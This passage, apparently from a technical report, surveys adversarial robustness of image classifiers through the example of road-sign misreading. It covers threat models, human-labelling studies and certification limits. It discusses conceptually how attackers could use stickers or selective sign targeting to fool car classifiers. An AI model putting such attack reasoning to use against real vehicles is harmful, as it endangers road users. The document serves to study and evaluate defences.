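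*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a distance under which similar pictures always have the same label is no easier than building a perfect classifier. The paper calls a distance aligned with c if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different one. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each sign, a program could classify any picture perfectly by choosing the label of the nearest example.

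If the distance is imperfect, there may be no single right radius. Suppose the distance is the number of changed pixels. Turning the 3 of a "30" into an 8 takes a couple of short strokes, while a harmless band of shadow can change hundreds of pixels. A radius too small to include the 8 also excludes the shadow, so the classifier may misread a shaded sign without breaking its guarantee. A radius large enough to include the shadow also includes the 8, and the corrupted-instance definition then requires the classifier to read the 8 as a 3. A classifier that resists small changes may still misread the shaded sign, since *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether such robustness carries over to large changes that leave the label unchanged.

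Diochnos and colleagues define the risk that matters as error-region risk and treat the other two risks as ways of approximating it. How good those approximations are depends on truth proximity, which researchers can test by showing altered pictures to people.

### Digits that people relabelled

If truth proximity fails, a classifier may keep its old answer when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named this fault excessive invariance. They built a network that can run backwards, and separated its internal description of a picture into the part that decides the label and everything else. They combined the deciding part from one picture with the rest from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same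 scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. They didn't limit the size of the change, so this experiment doesn't show whether truth proximity fails for small r.

Two later papers by an overlapping group added a limit on how much an image could be changed. They were *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Both used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because classifiers had come closest to being robust on it. For each digit, a program searched the training images for the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original to look as much like that example as the limit allowed. One version limited the number of pixels that could change, and successful changes altered about 26 of the 784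 on average. One illustration shows the program turning an 8 into a 3. The other version limited how much each pixel's value could change, to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the raters agreed on a new digit. The raters were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so the task was easy. With the limit of 0.4 per pixel, the program changed the digit that people saw in 37 per cent of cases. One of the researchers altered digits by hand under the same limit and succeeded in 88 per cent of cases. For the limit on the number of pixels changed, the papers report both 48 and 55 successes in 100, but only 48 fits their other counts.

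These alterations undermine a published guarantee. An earlier defence came with a proof that, for 87 per cent of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make the classifier depart from the original label. Tramèr and colleagues tested that classifier on the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit. It gave the original label for 96 per cent of them, but its label matched what people now saw for only 63 per cent. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched what people saw 12 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing. The proof is correct, but it bounds the corrupted-instance risk, which at this radius is a poor guide to the error-region risk.

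Training for robustness may make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on alterations of up to 0.3 per pixel that had changed what people saw. An ordinary network's labels matched people's on 33 per cent of these, while those of two networks designed to resist such changes matched on none. The 2019 paper gives weaker support, because its ordinary network also matched on none, and it did slightly worse than two of the robust networks on the few-pixel alterations. The better evidence is that when Tramèr's group trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, the networks' labels matched people's less and less often.

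A limit of 0.4 is very large, since it lets a pixel go from black almost to mid-grey, which is enough to draw a faint new stroke. These results therefore show that truth proximity can fail at a radius researchers have used, but not that it fails at the much smaller radii common for colour photographs.

### Photographs that people misread too

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck. The usual limit for these photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03 on the same scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained what was then the most robust classifier at this limit. It labelled 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test photographs correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They then examined the 2,629 attacked photographs that it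 mislabelled.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked photographs and rated their own confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions, and their average accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked photographs. The published totals imply that they gave the original label for roughly 64 per cent of the attacked photographs. GPT-4 did so for 44 per cent.

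Bartoldson and colleagues counted a photograph as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 photographs were invalid. In 39 per cent of the invalid ones, most raters made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The other invalid photographs did not clearly show any object.

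The roughly 280 photographs that misled both people and the classifier resemble the sign repainted as a convincing 80. The benchmark counts them as failures, although people give the same answer as the classifier. The unclear photographs differ because c(x′) may not exist for them. If it doesn't, a definition that requires a label has no correct answer to compare the output with, unless it allows the classifier to abstain.

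Removing the 727 photographs from the benchmark raises the classifier's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46 per cent on all 10,000 attacked photographs. From the trend across many training runs, they had predicted a similar ceiling of about 90 per cent for classifiers with unlimited computing power and data. If they are right, corrupted-instance accuracy on this benchmark will never reach 100 per cent, because the benchmark counts some answers as wrong that people would accept.

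The corrected score of 79.49 per cent is still not an error-region accuracy. The raters never saw the attacked versions of the 7,371 photographs that the classifier got right, and the estimate for people assumes that they would get all of these right too. The results on digits suggest that this assumption is wrong, because an attack may have changed what people see while the classifier kept the old label. A photograph that the researchers removed may also have another altered version, closer to the original, that people still read correctly and the classifier does not. Either possibility would make the true figure lower.

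The study also had only three raters, all of whom belonged to the team and presumably knew what it was looking for. They did not label every unaltered photograph correctly, so some of the "invalid" ones may have been hard to recognise before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and have put some of the photographs in a public quiz.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) informally reports the same effect in a lecture audience. When people saw pictures attacked within the 8/255 limit and a short list of possible labels, they chose the label the attacker had aimed for. One attack had turned a house into a road. The note gives no counts, but it argues for reconsidering whether benchmarks should record such cases as successful attacks.

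A classifier can resist small changes to ordinary photographs and still disagree with people about other pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers agreed with the person each time. In a fairer test, 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time, while people matched one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so they do not test truth proximity.

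None of these experiments used road signs. Signs have bold symbols in strong colours, so a change of 8/255 per colour value probably leaves most of them readable, at least when the camera is close. But stickers covering a tenth of the sign's face could easily close the gaps in a 3 and make it look like an 8. A manufacturer who reports corrupted-instance accuracy for such stickers would need evidence that none of them changes what people read. As with attack tests, showing people a sample of stickered signs can refute that claim but can't prove it.

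## Which signs and scenes the guarantee covers

A guarantee that stickers covering a tenth of a sign's face cannot cause a misreading does not cover shadows, tilted signs or posters. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) writes U(x) for the perturbation set of a sign x. His theory allows any set that contains at least one picture, so whoever states the guarantee has to choose the right set for a road sign.

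### System, environment and specification

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, borrow a format from engineers who prove software correct. Such a proof concerns a system, the environment in which it operates, and a specification of correct behaviour:

$$\text{system} \parallel \text{environment} \models \text{specification}$$

The line means that the system satisfies the specification while operating in that environment. Here the system is the classifier f, the environment is the attacker, and the specification is robustness. The classifier fails on a sign x if some picture x* meets three constraints:

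- Admissibility: x* belongs to a set of allowed inputs, such as pictures whose values all lie between 0 and 1.
- Distance: x* is no further than α from x, by some chosen measure μ.
- Target behaviour: f does what the attacker wants on x*, such as answering "yield", or giving any answer other than f(x).

The first two constraints together define U(x), and the third defines a wrong answer. Dreossi and colleagues mostly define it as a change in the classifier's prediction, but the third constraint could also compare the prediction with the correct label of either picture. Separating the definitions is useful because two engineers can agree on what a misreading is and still disagree about which stickers a car must withstand.

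### Limits on pixel change

Most published guarantees limit the size of the change δ = x* − x by a norm, which measures the whole change as one number. *SoK* (2020), a survey of provable robustness, lists three. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to individual values, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x*, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Some researchers also use ℓ0, the number of values that change. The limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 photographs is an ℓ∞ limit.

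The norms can rank the same changes very differently. The table below applies them to changes in a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes 0.03 brighter | 1,024 | 30.7 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| An upright black bar, 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel sideways | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Twelve white pixels turn black | 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 1 |

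The middle row shows why pixel distance is a poor measure of visible change. When the bar moves, 20 pixels on one side go from black to white and 20 on the other go from white to black, so the ℓ∞ distance is already 1, the largest possible. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people would barely notice a one-pixel shift of a whole image, although for most images it is a large change by any of these norms. Turning twelve pixels black is no larger a change than moving the bar by any norm in the table, yet it could close the gaps in a small 3.

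Borji (2022) makes the same complaint in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* and adds that a norm treats all pixels alike, although edge pixels matter more to people.

A small ℓ∞ limit covers faint noise over the whole picture, including patterns that no sticker or lamp could produce. It excludes stickers, most shadows and any noticeable tilt. A tester who has both the original and the altered picture can subtract one from the other to check whether the change is within the limit. A car on the road can't do this because it receives only the altered picture.

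### Patches, physical conditions and simulators

A patch set lets the attacker replace everything inside one region of limited area. On a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a square of 10 by 10 covers just under a tenth. A program can try all 529 positions of the square one by one, but not all of its roughly 10^722 possible contents. The set includes garish stickers that a limit on the change to each pixel would exclude. It omits two separate stickers and a thin band around the rim, even when they cover less area than the square. An ℓ0 limit that allows changes to a tenth of the pixels would include both. Gilmer and colleagues remark that the well-known stop-sign stickers count as a "small" change only under a generous limit of this kind. Membership is again easy to check given both pictures.

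The designer can also define a set by giving ranges to physical conditions such as the angle of the sign, the strength of the light and the amount of dirt. Mądry includes rotation and translation among the changes an attacker might make, and one of his slides shows a revolver that a classifier labels "mouse trap" after such a change. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers can handle rotations by limiting the norm of the rotation's parameters instead of the norm of the pixel changes. A 20-degree tilt then has size 20, however many pixels it changes.

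This set covers conditions that drivers meet every day, and a road engineer can understand its limits. It omits any change that has no parameter, so a set defined by angle, light and dirt excludes all stickers. Someone standing at the junction can measure the angle and the light, but it's much harder to tell from a photograph alone whether the conditions were within range. Dirt also needs a model of where it lands on the sign, because an attacker can put it where it is more likely to fool the classifier than dirt left by rain.

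A simulator can generate the whole scene. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, start from the problem that nobody can formally describe the set of all photographs that contain a pedestrian. They therefore define the covered set as every picture that a simulator g can produce from its settings s. For a street scene, the settings would include the objects present, their positions and the weather. The property to prove has the form

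$$\text{for every setting } s:\quad \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s))\big)$$

For a sign classifier, Φ could require the answer "stop" whenever the simulator settings s place a stop sign in view. The settings determine the correct label, so nobody has to label the picture by hand. The claim also covers pictures the simulator has not yet produced, whereas a test drive in the simulator covers only the scenes it visits.

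Girard-Satabin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. Their simulator is a short script that draws white dots on a black square, and a small network must signal a change of direction exactly when a dot lies in the bottom half. Even at 9 by 9 pixels, there are 2^81 such pictures, or about 2.4 × 10^24. They announce a formal proof for the toy network in the abstract but defer the experimental results to a later version. The example also avoids the main difficulty, because a one-line rule defines an obstacle. For a realistic simulator, a prover would need formal descriptions of both the simulator and the network, which they leave for future work.

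A simulated set omits whatever the programmers left out. Gilmer and colleagues mention that shops sell T-shirts with speed-limit signs on them, and few simulators are likely to include these. The simulator can easily generate images in the set, but it is hard to tell whether a given image belongs to it. A real photograph will almost never match a simulated image pixel for pixel, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover any image the car's camera records. Applying the proof to real roads requires assuming that the classifier treats real and simulated images alike.

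The last option is to cover every image. This omits nothing, and it is trivial to check whether an image is covered. But most pixel arrays are noise and have no correct sign label, so the guarantee would have to specify what f should do with them. Montasser describes algorithms with guarantees for arbitrary test inputs, but these algorithms may decline to answer some inputs. They also receive inputs in batches, and a car approaching a junction can't wait for a large batch.

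### What a sign attacker is free to do

Gilmer and colleagues approach the choice by sorting attackers into five classes, based on what they may present to the classifier and whether they must start from a picture someone else chose. The road examples in the table were written for this report.

| Class | What the attacker may present | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | Faint noise in the camera's picture of one stop sign |
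| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Stickers on one stop sign that drivers can still read |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to a person like a real input | An advertisement that the car reads as a speed limit |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Any stop sign, anywhere, in any condition |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A sheet of printed noise, or a bag over the sign |

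"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no real product whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes. It more easily found examples of attackers with looser constraints. A pirate who streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but his viewers will put up with odd cropping. A spammer can write his message from scratch as long as it advertises something. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything he likes in front of its face-recognition camera.

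Attacks on road signs fall into several classes. Someone who wants cars to miss a particular stop sign without human drivers noticing anything wrong is making a content-preserving change. If any junction in town will do, he can also choose the sign, and his attack is better described as content-constrained input. The poster designs that imitate logos are non-suspicious inputs. Someone who needs to fool one car once, with nobody around, is limited only by what he can physically build, and he may knock the sign over instead of attacking the classifier if he can.

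None of these people needs to make an invisible change. Borji argues that nobody can police every input and that an attacker can wait until no one is watching, in reply to the usual argument for assuming invisibility, which is that somebody would notice an altered sign and report it. A visible sticker may not last long on a busy road, but it does harm as soon as one car misreads it. For stop signs, a guarantee should therefore cover at least the content-preserving class, for any sign the attacker chooses. No one has a formula for that class, so a designer has to approximate it with patches, parameters or a simulator.

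### All signs, most signs, or the signs in a test set

Once U is fixed, the guarantee must also specify which signs x it covers. The strongest version covers every sign. A weaker one covers most signs from a distribution D, the mix of signs that cars ordinarily encounter. It requires a robust accuracy of at least 1 − η, where η is the largest allowed share of signs that an attacker can exploit. A third version makes a separate claim about each sign in a test set and none about any other sign. All three take the worst case over alterations, so a reader who sees "worst case" in a paper may assume that it also applies to the choice of sign.

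The strongest version of the guarantee fails if it covers every image and not only real signs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call f globally robust if any two images within distance ε of each other get the same label, a property they describe as intractable to verify. A classifier that satisfied it would also be useless. One can turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a yield sign in steps no larger than ε, and the definition requires the same label at every step, so both signs get the same label. A useful classifier must change its label somewhere, and a guarantee can only require that it does so away from the signs that matter.

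Mangal and colleagues make this requirement explicit. They assume that signs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, and that truth proximity holds for changes of up to ε. Under these assumptions, the share of signs on which f is provably right and provably stable is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within ε. In this theorem, the attacker sees the sign before choosing the change, but the sign is still drawn at random from D.

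An attacker is much more likely to succeed if he can choose which sign to attack. Suppose a town has 1,000 stop signs and the classifier is robust on 99 per cent of them, so that some permitted sticker fools it on the other ten. An attacker assigned a sign at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting one he can exploit. An attacker with a copy of the model can photograph all 1,000 signs, search by computer for a harmful sticker for each, and drive to one of the ten. If his search finds the stickers that exist, and they work on the street as they did on the computer, he succeeds every time. Even if he examines only 100 signs chosen at random, the chance that at least one is exploitable is roughly 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. With 300 signs, it is about 95 per cent.

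Gilmer and colleagues describe the usual robustness score as an expectation over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for, or looks up, an ordinary input that the model gets wrong. Some defences reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier. On one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors near ordinary inputs even when the model misclassified fewer than one in 100 million of those inputs.

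Random testing can't rule out such rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

Claims about a test set extend to the distribution it was drawn from, with a margin for sampling error. Suppose someone proves robustness for 9,900 of 10,000 test signs drawn independently from D. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Mangal and colleagues recommend for this step, then gives 99 per cent confidence that the classifier is robust on at least about 97.5 per cent of signs from D. No finite sample can establish that it is robust on all of them.

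A road authority could also narrow the gap by listing every stop sign in a town and requiring a proof for each, so that the attacker would have no unlisted sign to choose. U would still have to include the many distances and angles from which a camera can see each sign.

### The dispute over norm limits

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that guarantees against norm-limited changes match no realistic attack on a sign. A real attacker can choose which junction to target and cover half the sign, but the usual rules allow neither. Mangal and colleagues summarise the objection by saying that the norm-limited attacker is too weak, because real attackers face no such limit, and also too strong, because he can set every pixel separately, which requires complete control of the classifier's input.

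Carlini and colleagues, who include Mądry, concede that this threat model is "highly limited" but defend it because it is well defined. An experiment can contradict a claim about all changes within ε, and an attacker who goes beyond ε has not broken the defence, although he may have shown that it is of little practical use. They add that a classifier that fails against norm-limited changes will "almost certainly" fail in more realistic settings too. Mangal and colleagues call norm robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, describes it as necessary but not sufficient. Goodfellow co-wrote both the criticism of norm limits and Carlini's defence of them, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant norm-limited examples as an easily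 evaluated toy problem.

Both sides agree that the guarantee isn't sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which Mądry's group had designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and which nobody had broken within that limit. When they altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image, much like a scratch across a road sign, also caused errors, typically within six tries and with no access to the model's parameters.

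Whether the guarantee is *necessary* depends on which sets one compares. If a larger set contains every picture in a smaller one, a guarantee for the larger set implies one for the smaller. The set of all content-preserving changes contains a small norm ball, provided that truth proximity holds inside the ball. The defenders are therefore right that a guarantee for all content-preserving changes requires one for the ball.

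A guarantee against patches does not imply a guarantee against small changes to every pixel, or the reverse. Two toy classifiers for 1,000-pixel pictures illustrate this. The first answers "stop" if more than half of the pixels are brighter than 0.5. If every pixel is 0.52, no patch over a tenth of the area can change the answer, because 900 bright pixels remain. But darkening every pixel by 0.03, which is barely visible, brings them all to 0.49 and changes the answer. The second classifier answers "stop" if the average brightness exceeds 0.5. If every pixel is 0.55, the same darkening lowers the average only to 0.52 and the answer stays the same, but a black patch over a tenth of the area lowers the average to 0.495 and changes it.

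Carlini's "almost certainly" is therefore a prediction about the networks people train in practice, and it may well be a good one. It gives a buyer reason to be suspicious of a classifier that fails under faint noise, but not to reject a proof that covers only stickers, because someone who can only put stickers on signs can't add 0.03 to every pixel.

The defenders also argue that work on norms has wider benefits, and Mangal and colleagues cite findings that norm robustness improves robustness to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues, however, report that the best solutions seem not to generalise. Both could be right about different changes, but neither paper tests road signs.

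### Sets that follow the task

One way to resolve the dispute is to measure changes by how much they matter. Some researchers do this with a second neural network, trained to estimate how similar two pictures look to people. Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker could fool both networks at once, which would make any proof that relies on the second one unsound. They also doubt that anyone can formally specify similarity of meaning between arbitrary images.

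Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure that needs no second network. Their motivating example is a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation can each change the photograph by 240/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and it still shows a rose hip. A fourth change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else, so no ℓ∞ limit can allow the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

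They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the correct label, and write g(x, u) for the distance at which that first happens. The threat of a change δ is then

$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the picture in the direction u. Suppose that a "30" becomes an "80" after 10 units in a certain direction. A change of 5 units straight along it has a threat of at least 0.5. A change of 50 units at right angles to this and every other unsafe direction has a threat of zero.

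If the threat is below 1, the correct label cannot have changed, because δ either points in a safe direction or points in an unsafe one and stops short of the boundary. Restricting changes to those with a threat below 1 therefore guarantees truth proximity, which no norm limit can do. But computing g requires the correct label for every picture, which nobody has.

The practical version estimates the unsafe directions from training pictures with other labels. Membership in the resulting set is easy to compute, and because the set is convex, existing attack programs can search it with little modification. Muthukumar and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their measure separates safe changes from unsafe ones about as well as DreamSim, a leading network trained on human similarity judgements. But the estimate lacks the built-in assurance, because a change can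 lead towards a kind of picture missing from the training data.

Road signs might suit this approach better than rose hips do, because there are few classes and each has an official design. A designer could work out the directions from "30" to every other speed limit in advance, although these would change with the camera's angle and distance. The theory assumes that every picture has exactly one correct label, which may not be true of a stop sign half covered with posters.

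## Human judgement as the standard of correctness

So far we have assumed that the labelling c is correct. The naive property, that the machine must never read a sign differently from a person, suggests defining c(x) as whatever a person reads in the picture x.

Human judgement is a natural standard because road authorities design signs for people to read. It also supplies the labels that benchmarks lack for altered pictures, since one can show an altered picture x′ to someone and ask which sign they see.

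### An oracle with its own sense of similarity

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017) includes human judgement in its definition of robustness. It uses an oracle, a decision process that generates the true labels for one task, with finite knowledge and no noise. For pictures, the oracle is often a group of human annotators. For malicious PDF files, it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and records what happens.

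In their account, the machine and the person each extract features from the picture, then apply a simple rule to those features to get a label. Each has its own measure of the distance between two pictures, d_M for the machine and d_P for the person, which depends only on the features it extracts. Two photographs of a "30" sign against different backgrounds differ in thousands of pixels, but if the person looks only at the number, d_P is close to zero.

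An adversarial example is then an altered picture x′ that looks similar to the person and keeps its correct label, but changes the machine's answer:

$$f(x')\neq f(x),\qquad d_P(x,x')<\delta,\qquad c(x')=c(x)$$

A classifier is "strong-robust" if such pairs are rare enough:

$$\Pr\big[f(x)=f(x')\ \big|\ c(x)=c(x'),\ d_P(x,x')<\delta\big]>1-\eta$$

The number η is the share of exceptions that the definition tolerates, and an attacker would of course look for the exceptions. The main theorem concerns the stricter case in which they have probability zero. It assumes that f gives the same label to any two pictures within some distance δ′ of each other by the machine's own measure, apart from negligible exceptions. Then f is strong-robust if and only if, for every pair of pictures,

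$$d_P(x,x')<\delta\ \Rightarrow\ d_M(x,x')<\delta'$$

In words, any two pictures that a person finds similar must also be similar to the machine.

A classifier can fail this condition even if it agrees with people on ordinary signs. Suppose a person tells "30" from "80" by a single feature u, which measures how far the gaps in the first digit have closed, and answers 80 when u is above 0.5. The machine also uses the tint of the sign's rim, v, and answers 80 when u + v is above 0.5. On ordinary signs v is practically zero, so the machine and the person agree. An attacker takes a sign with u = 0.1 and tints the rim until v = 0.5. Nothing relevant to the person has changed, so d_P is zero, but the machine's sum has risen from 0.1 to 0.6 and it answers 80.

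Wang, Gao and Qi prove that a single unnecessary feature like v destroys strong robustness, however accurate the classifier is on ordinary pictures. They suggest that one attack often works on several networks because the networks may have learned similar unnecessary features.

A classifier that lacks a feature people need has the opposite problem. If it uses only the outline of a sign, it can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign, but no sticker inside the outline will change its output. A constant classifier is also strong-robust, as they acknowledge, because the definition, like prediction change, compares f(x′) with f(x).

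The "only if" half of the theorem holds only when d_M is restricted to features that can affect the answer. Without this restriction, the constant classifier is a counterexample. It could compute the rim tint, ignore it, and always answer "stop". It would then be strong-robust even though the tint made d_M large for pictures that people find alike.

The harder problem is that nobody can write down d_P. Wang, Gao and Qi say that doing so is normally difficult. They add that an oracle may exist but be too slow to replace the classifier, as when a mail server would have to run every attachment in a virtual machine. For road signs the oracle is a person, but a car can't consult one at every junction, and an engineer can't compute d_P from people's answers. The theorem helps explain why classifiers fail, but engineers can't use it to certify that a particular classifier won't fail.

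### Pictures that people no longer recognise

The oracle definition covers only alterations that leave the person's label unchanged. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) covers alterations that change the label, using a logic for statements about datasets.

Kawamoto starts with a natural first attempt. If a person sees a panda in the original picture, and the altered picture is within distance ε of it, the classifier must not answer "gibbon". This has two faults. It tolerates no errors at all, and it still applies when a shift or rotation has left a picture that people would no longer call a panda. The revised version asks what a person sees in the *altered* picture:

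$$\Pr\big[f(x')=\ell\ \big|\ c(x')=\ell\big]>1-\delta$$

Here ℓ is a label, such as "30", and δ is now the tolerated share of errors. The claim about 30 covers only pictures in which a person sees a 30. If somebody convincingly repaints a 30 as an 80, the claim about 80 applies, and "80" is the right answer. If a manufacturer makes the claim for every label, it is close to the error-region definition with people supplying c, except that it leaves out pictures that people can't read.

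In the logic, the operator K in front of a statement means that the statement holds for every dataset an attacker could make by altering each picture by at most ε. Kawamoto combines it with two standard measures of performance, which for stop signs would be:

- Recall, the share of the stop signs people see that the classifier also reports. K Recall limits attacks that hide signs.
- Precision, the share of the classifier's "stop" reports for which people also see a stop sign. K Precision limits attacks that fake them.

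Kawamoto gives the example of a pedestrian crossing the road. Robust recall keeps the car from hitting her, and robust precision keeps it from braking when no one is there and being hit from behind.

Precision also covers a case that recall does not. Suppose an attacker smears a stop sign until nobody can read it, and f still outputs "stop". This is an error under the precision statement but not under the recall statement, which applies only to pictures in which people see a stop sign. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* studies attacks of this kind, which change a picture a great deal while keeping the model's output the same.

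When recall counts only the signs people can still read, an attacker can lower it by making correctly classified signs unreadable. Suppose he can make the classifier misclassify 5 of 100 stop signs. If all 100 stay readable, recall is 95 per cent. But K covers every dataset he could produce, including one in which he has smeared the other 95 signs beyond recognition. Only the five misclassified signs then count, so recall is zero. If ε is large enough to make signs unreadable, a requirement of 95 per cent recall can become a requirement of no misclassifications.

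The logic makes every part of the claim precise except c, and Kawamoto does not claim that anyone can check these formulas in full. An attacker's possible datasets are too many to list, and a basic statement such as "this picture shows a panda" has no mathematical definition, so checking it requires experiments with people.

### People misread signs

Wang, Gao and Qi assume a noise-free oracle and leave noisy ones to future work. Human judgements are noisy, and results on GTSRB suggest how noisy. Stallkamp and colleagues compared people with machines on it in 2012, and the figure usually cited for human accuracy is 98.84 per cent. *Total Recall* (2018) lists this figure with the scores of nine programs, three of which did better. Later papers disagree about whose accuracy it is. *MicronNet* (2018) gives 98.8 per cent as average human performance, while *A novel pLSA based Traffic Signs Classification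 System* (2015) gives 98.84 per cent as the best human performance.

*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reports that a group of networks made 68 errors on the test images, about half as many as people made. For more than 80 per cent of those errors, the networks' second choice was correct.

These numbers expose a problem with the naive property. The test set has 12,630 images. At 98.84 per cent accuracy, a person would mislabel about 147 of them, while the best classifier, at 99.71 per cent, mislabels about 37. So the classifier must be right and the person wrong on at least 110 images. If that person's reading defines c, those images all count as classifier errors, and a manufacturer could improve the classifier's score by training it to make human mistakes.

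The best reply is to define correctness by the judgement of a person with a better view of the sign. The smallest GTSRB images are only 15 pixels square, and someone who misreads one might easily read the sign itself from five metres away. The benchmark must already rely on a similar standard, because people's accuracy on it could be measured at 98.84 per cent only if the labels came from somewhere other than those people's answers.

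But if the person judging has a better view than the picture gives, c depends on the sign itself. At 15 pixels square, a distant "30" and a distant "80" might produce exactly the same blurred patch, though someone who walked up to the two signs would label them differently. No classifier that receives only the picture could get both right.

### People can be fooled

An occasional mistake matters less than one an attacker can cause on purpose. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks designed for machines also work on people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. They changed each pixel by at most 32 on the 0–255 scale, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Each of 38 people then saw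 pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Extra noise alone does not explain this, because they generally made fewer mistakes when the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They picked the label that the attack aimed for more often than chance.

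Without a time limit, people generally still gave these pictures their original labels. This suggests a simple repair, defining c as the label a person gives when they have no time limit.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a larger effect that slightly longer viewing did not remove (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023). They used networks trained to resist small changes as guides for altering photographs, then showed people each result for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed. At an ℓ2 limit of 30, people failed to name the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had very little effect on people at the same limit.

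If the picture's values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 30 spread evenly over all 150,528 values is about 0.08 per value. This is two and a half times the CIFAR-10 limit, but random changes of the same overall size do not disrupt people's judgements. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, which Gaziv and colleagues describe as the natural range, made little difference. They don't report results for unlimited viewing time.

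It isn't clear that anyone in this experiment was fooled. The researchers scored each answer against the label of the original photograph, so someone who called an altered dog a cat was marked wrong. But the alteration may have turned the photograph into a fair picture of a cat, as seems to have happened with some of the CIFAR-10 photographs that Bartoldson's team examined. If people define c, the altered photograph counts as a cat and the answer was correct. Elsayed and colleagues avoid the problem by relying on the judgement of viewers who aren't rushed, and they concede that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

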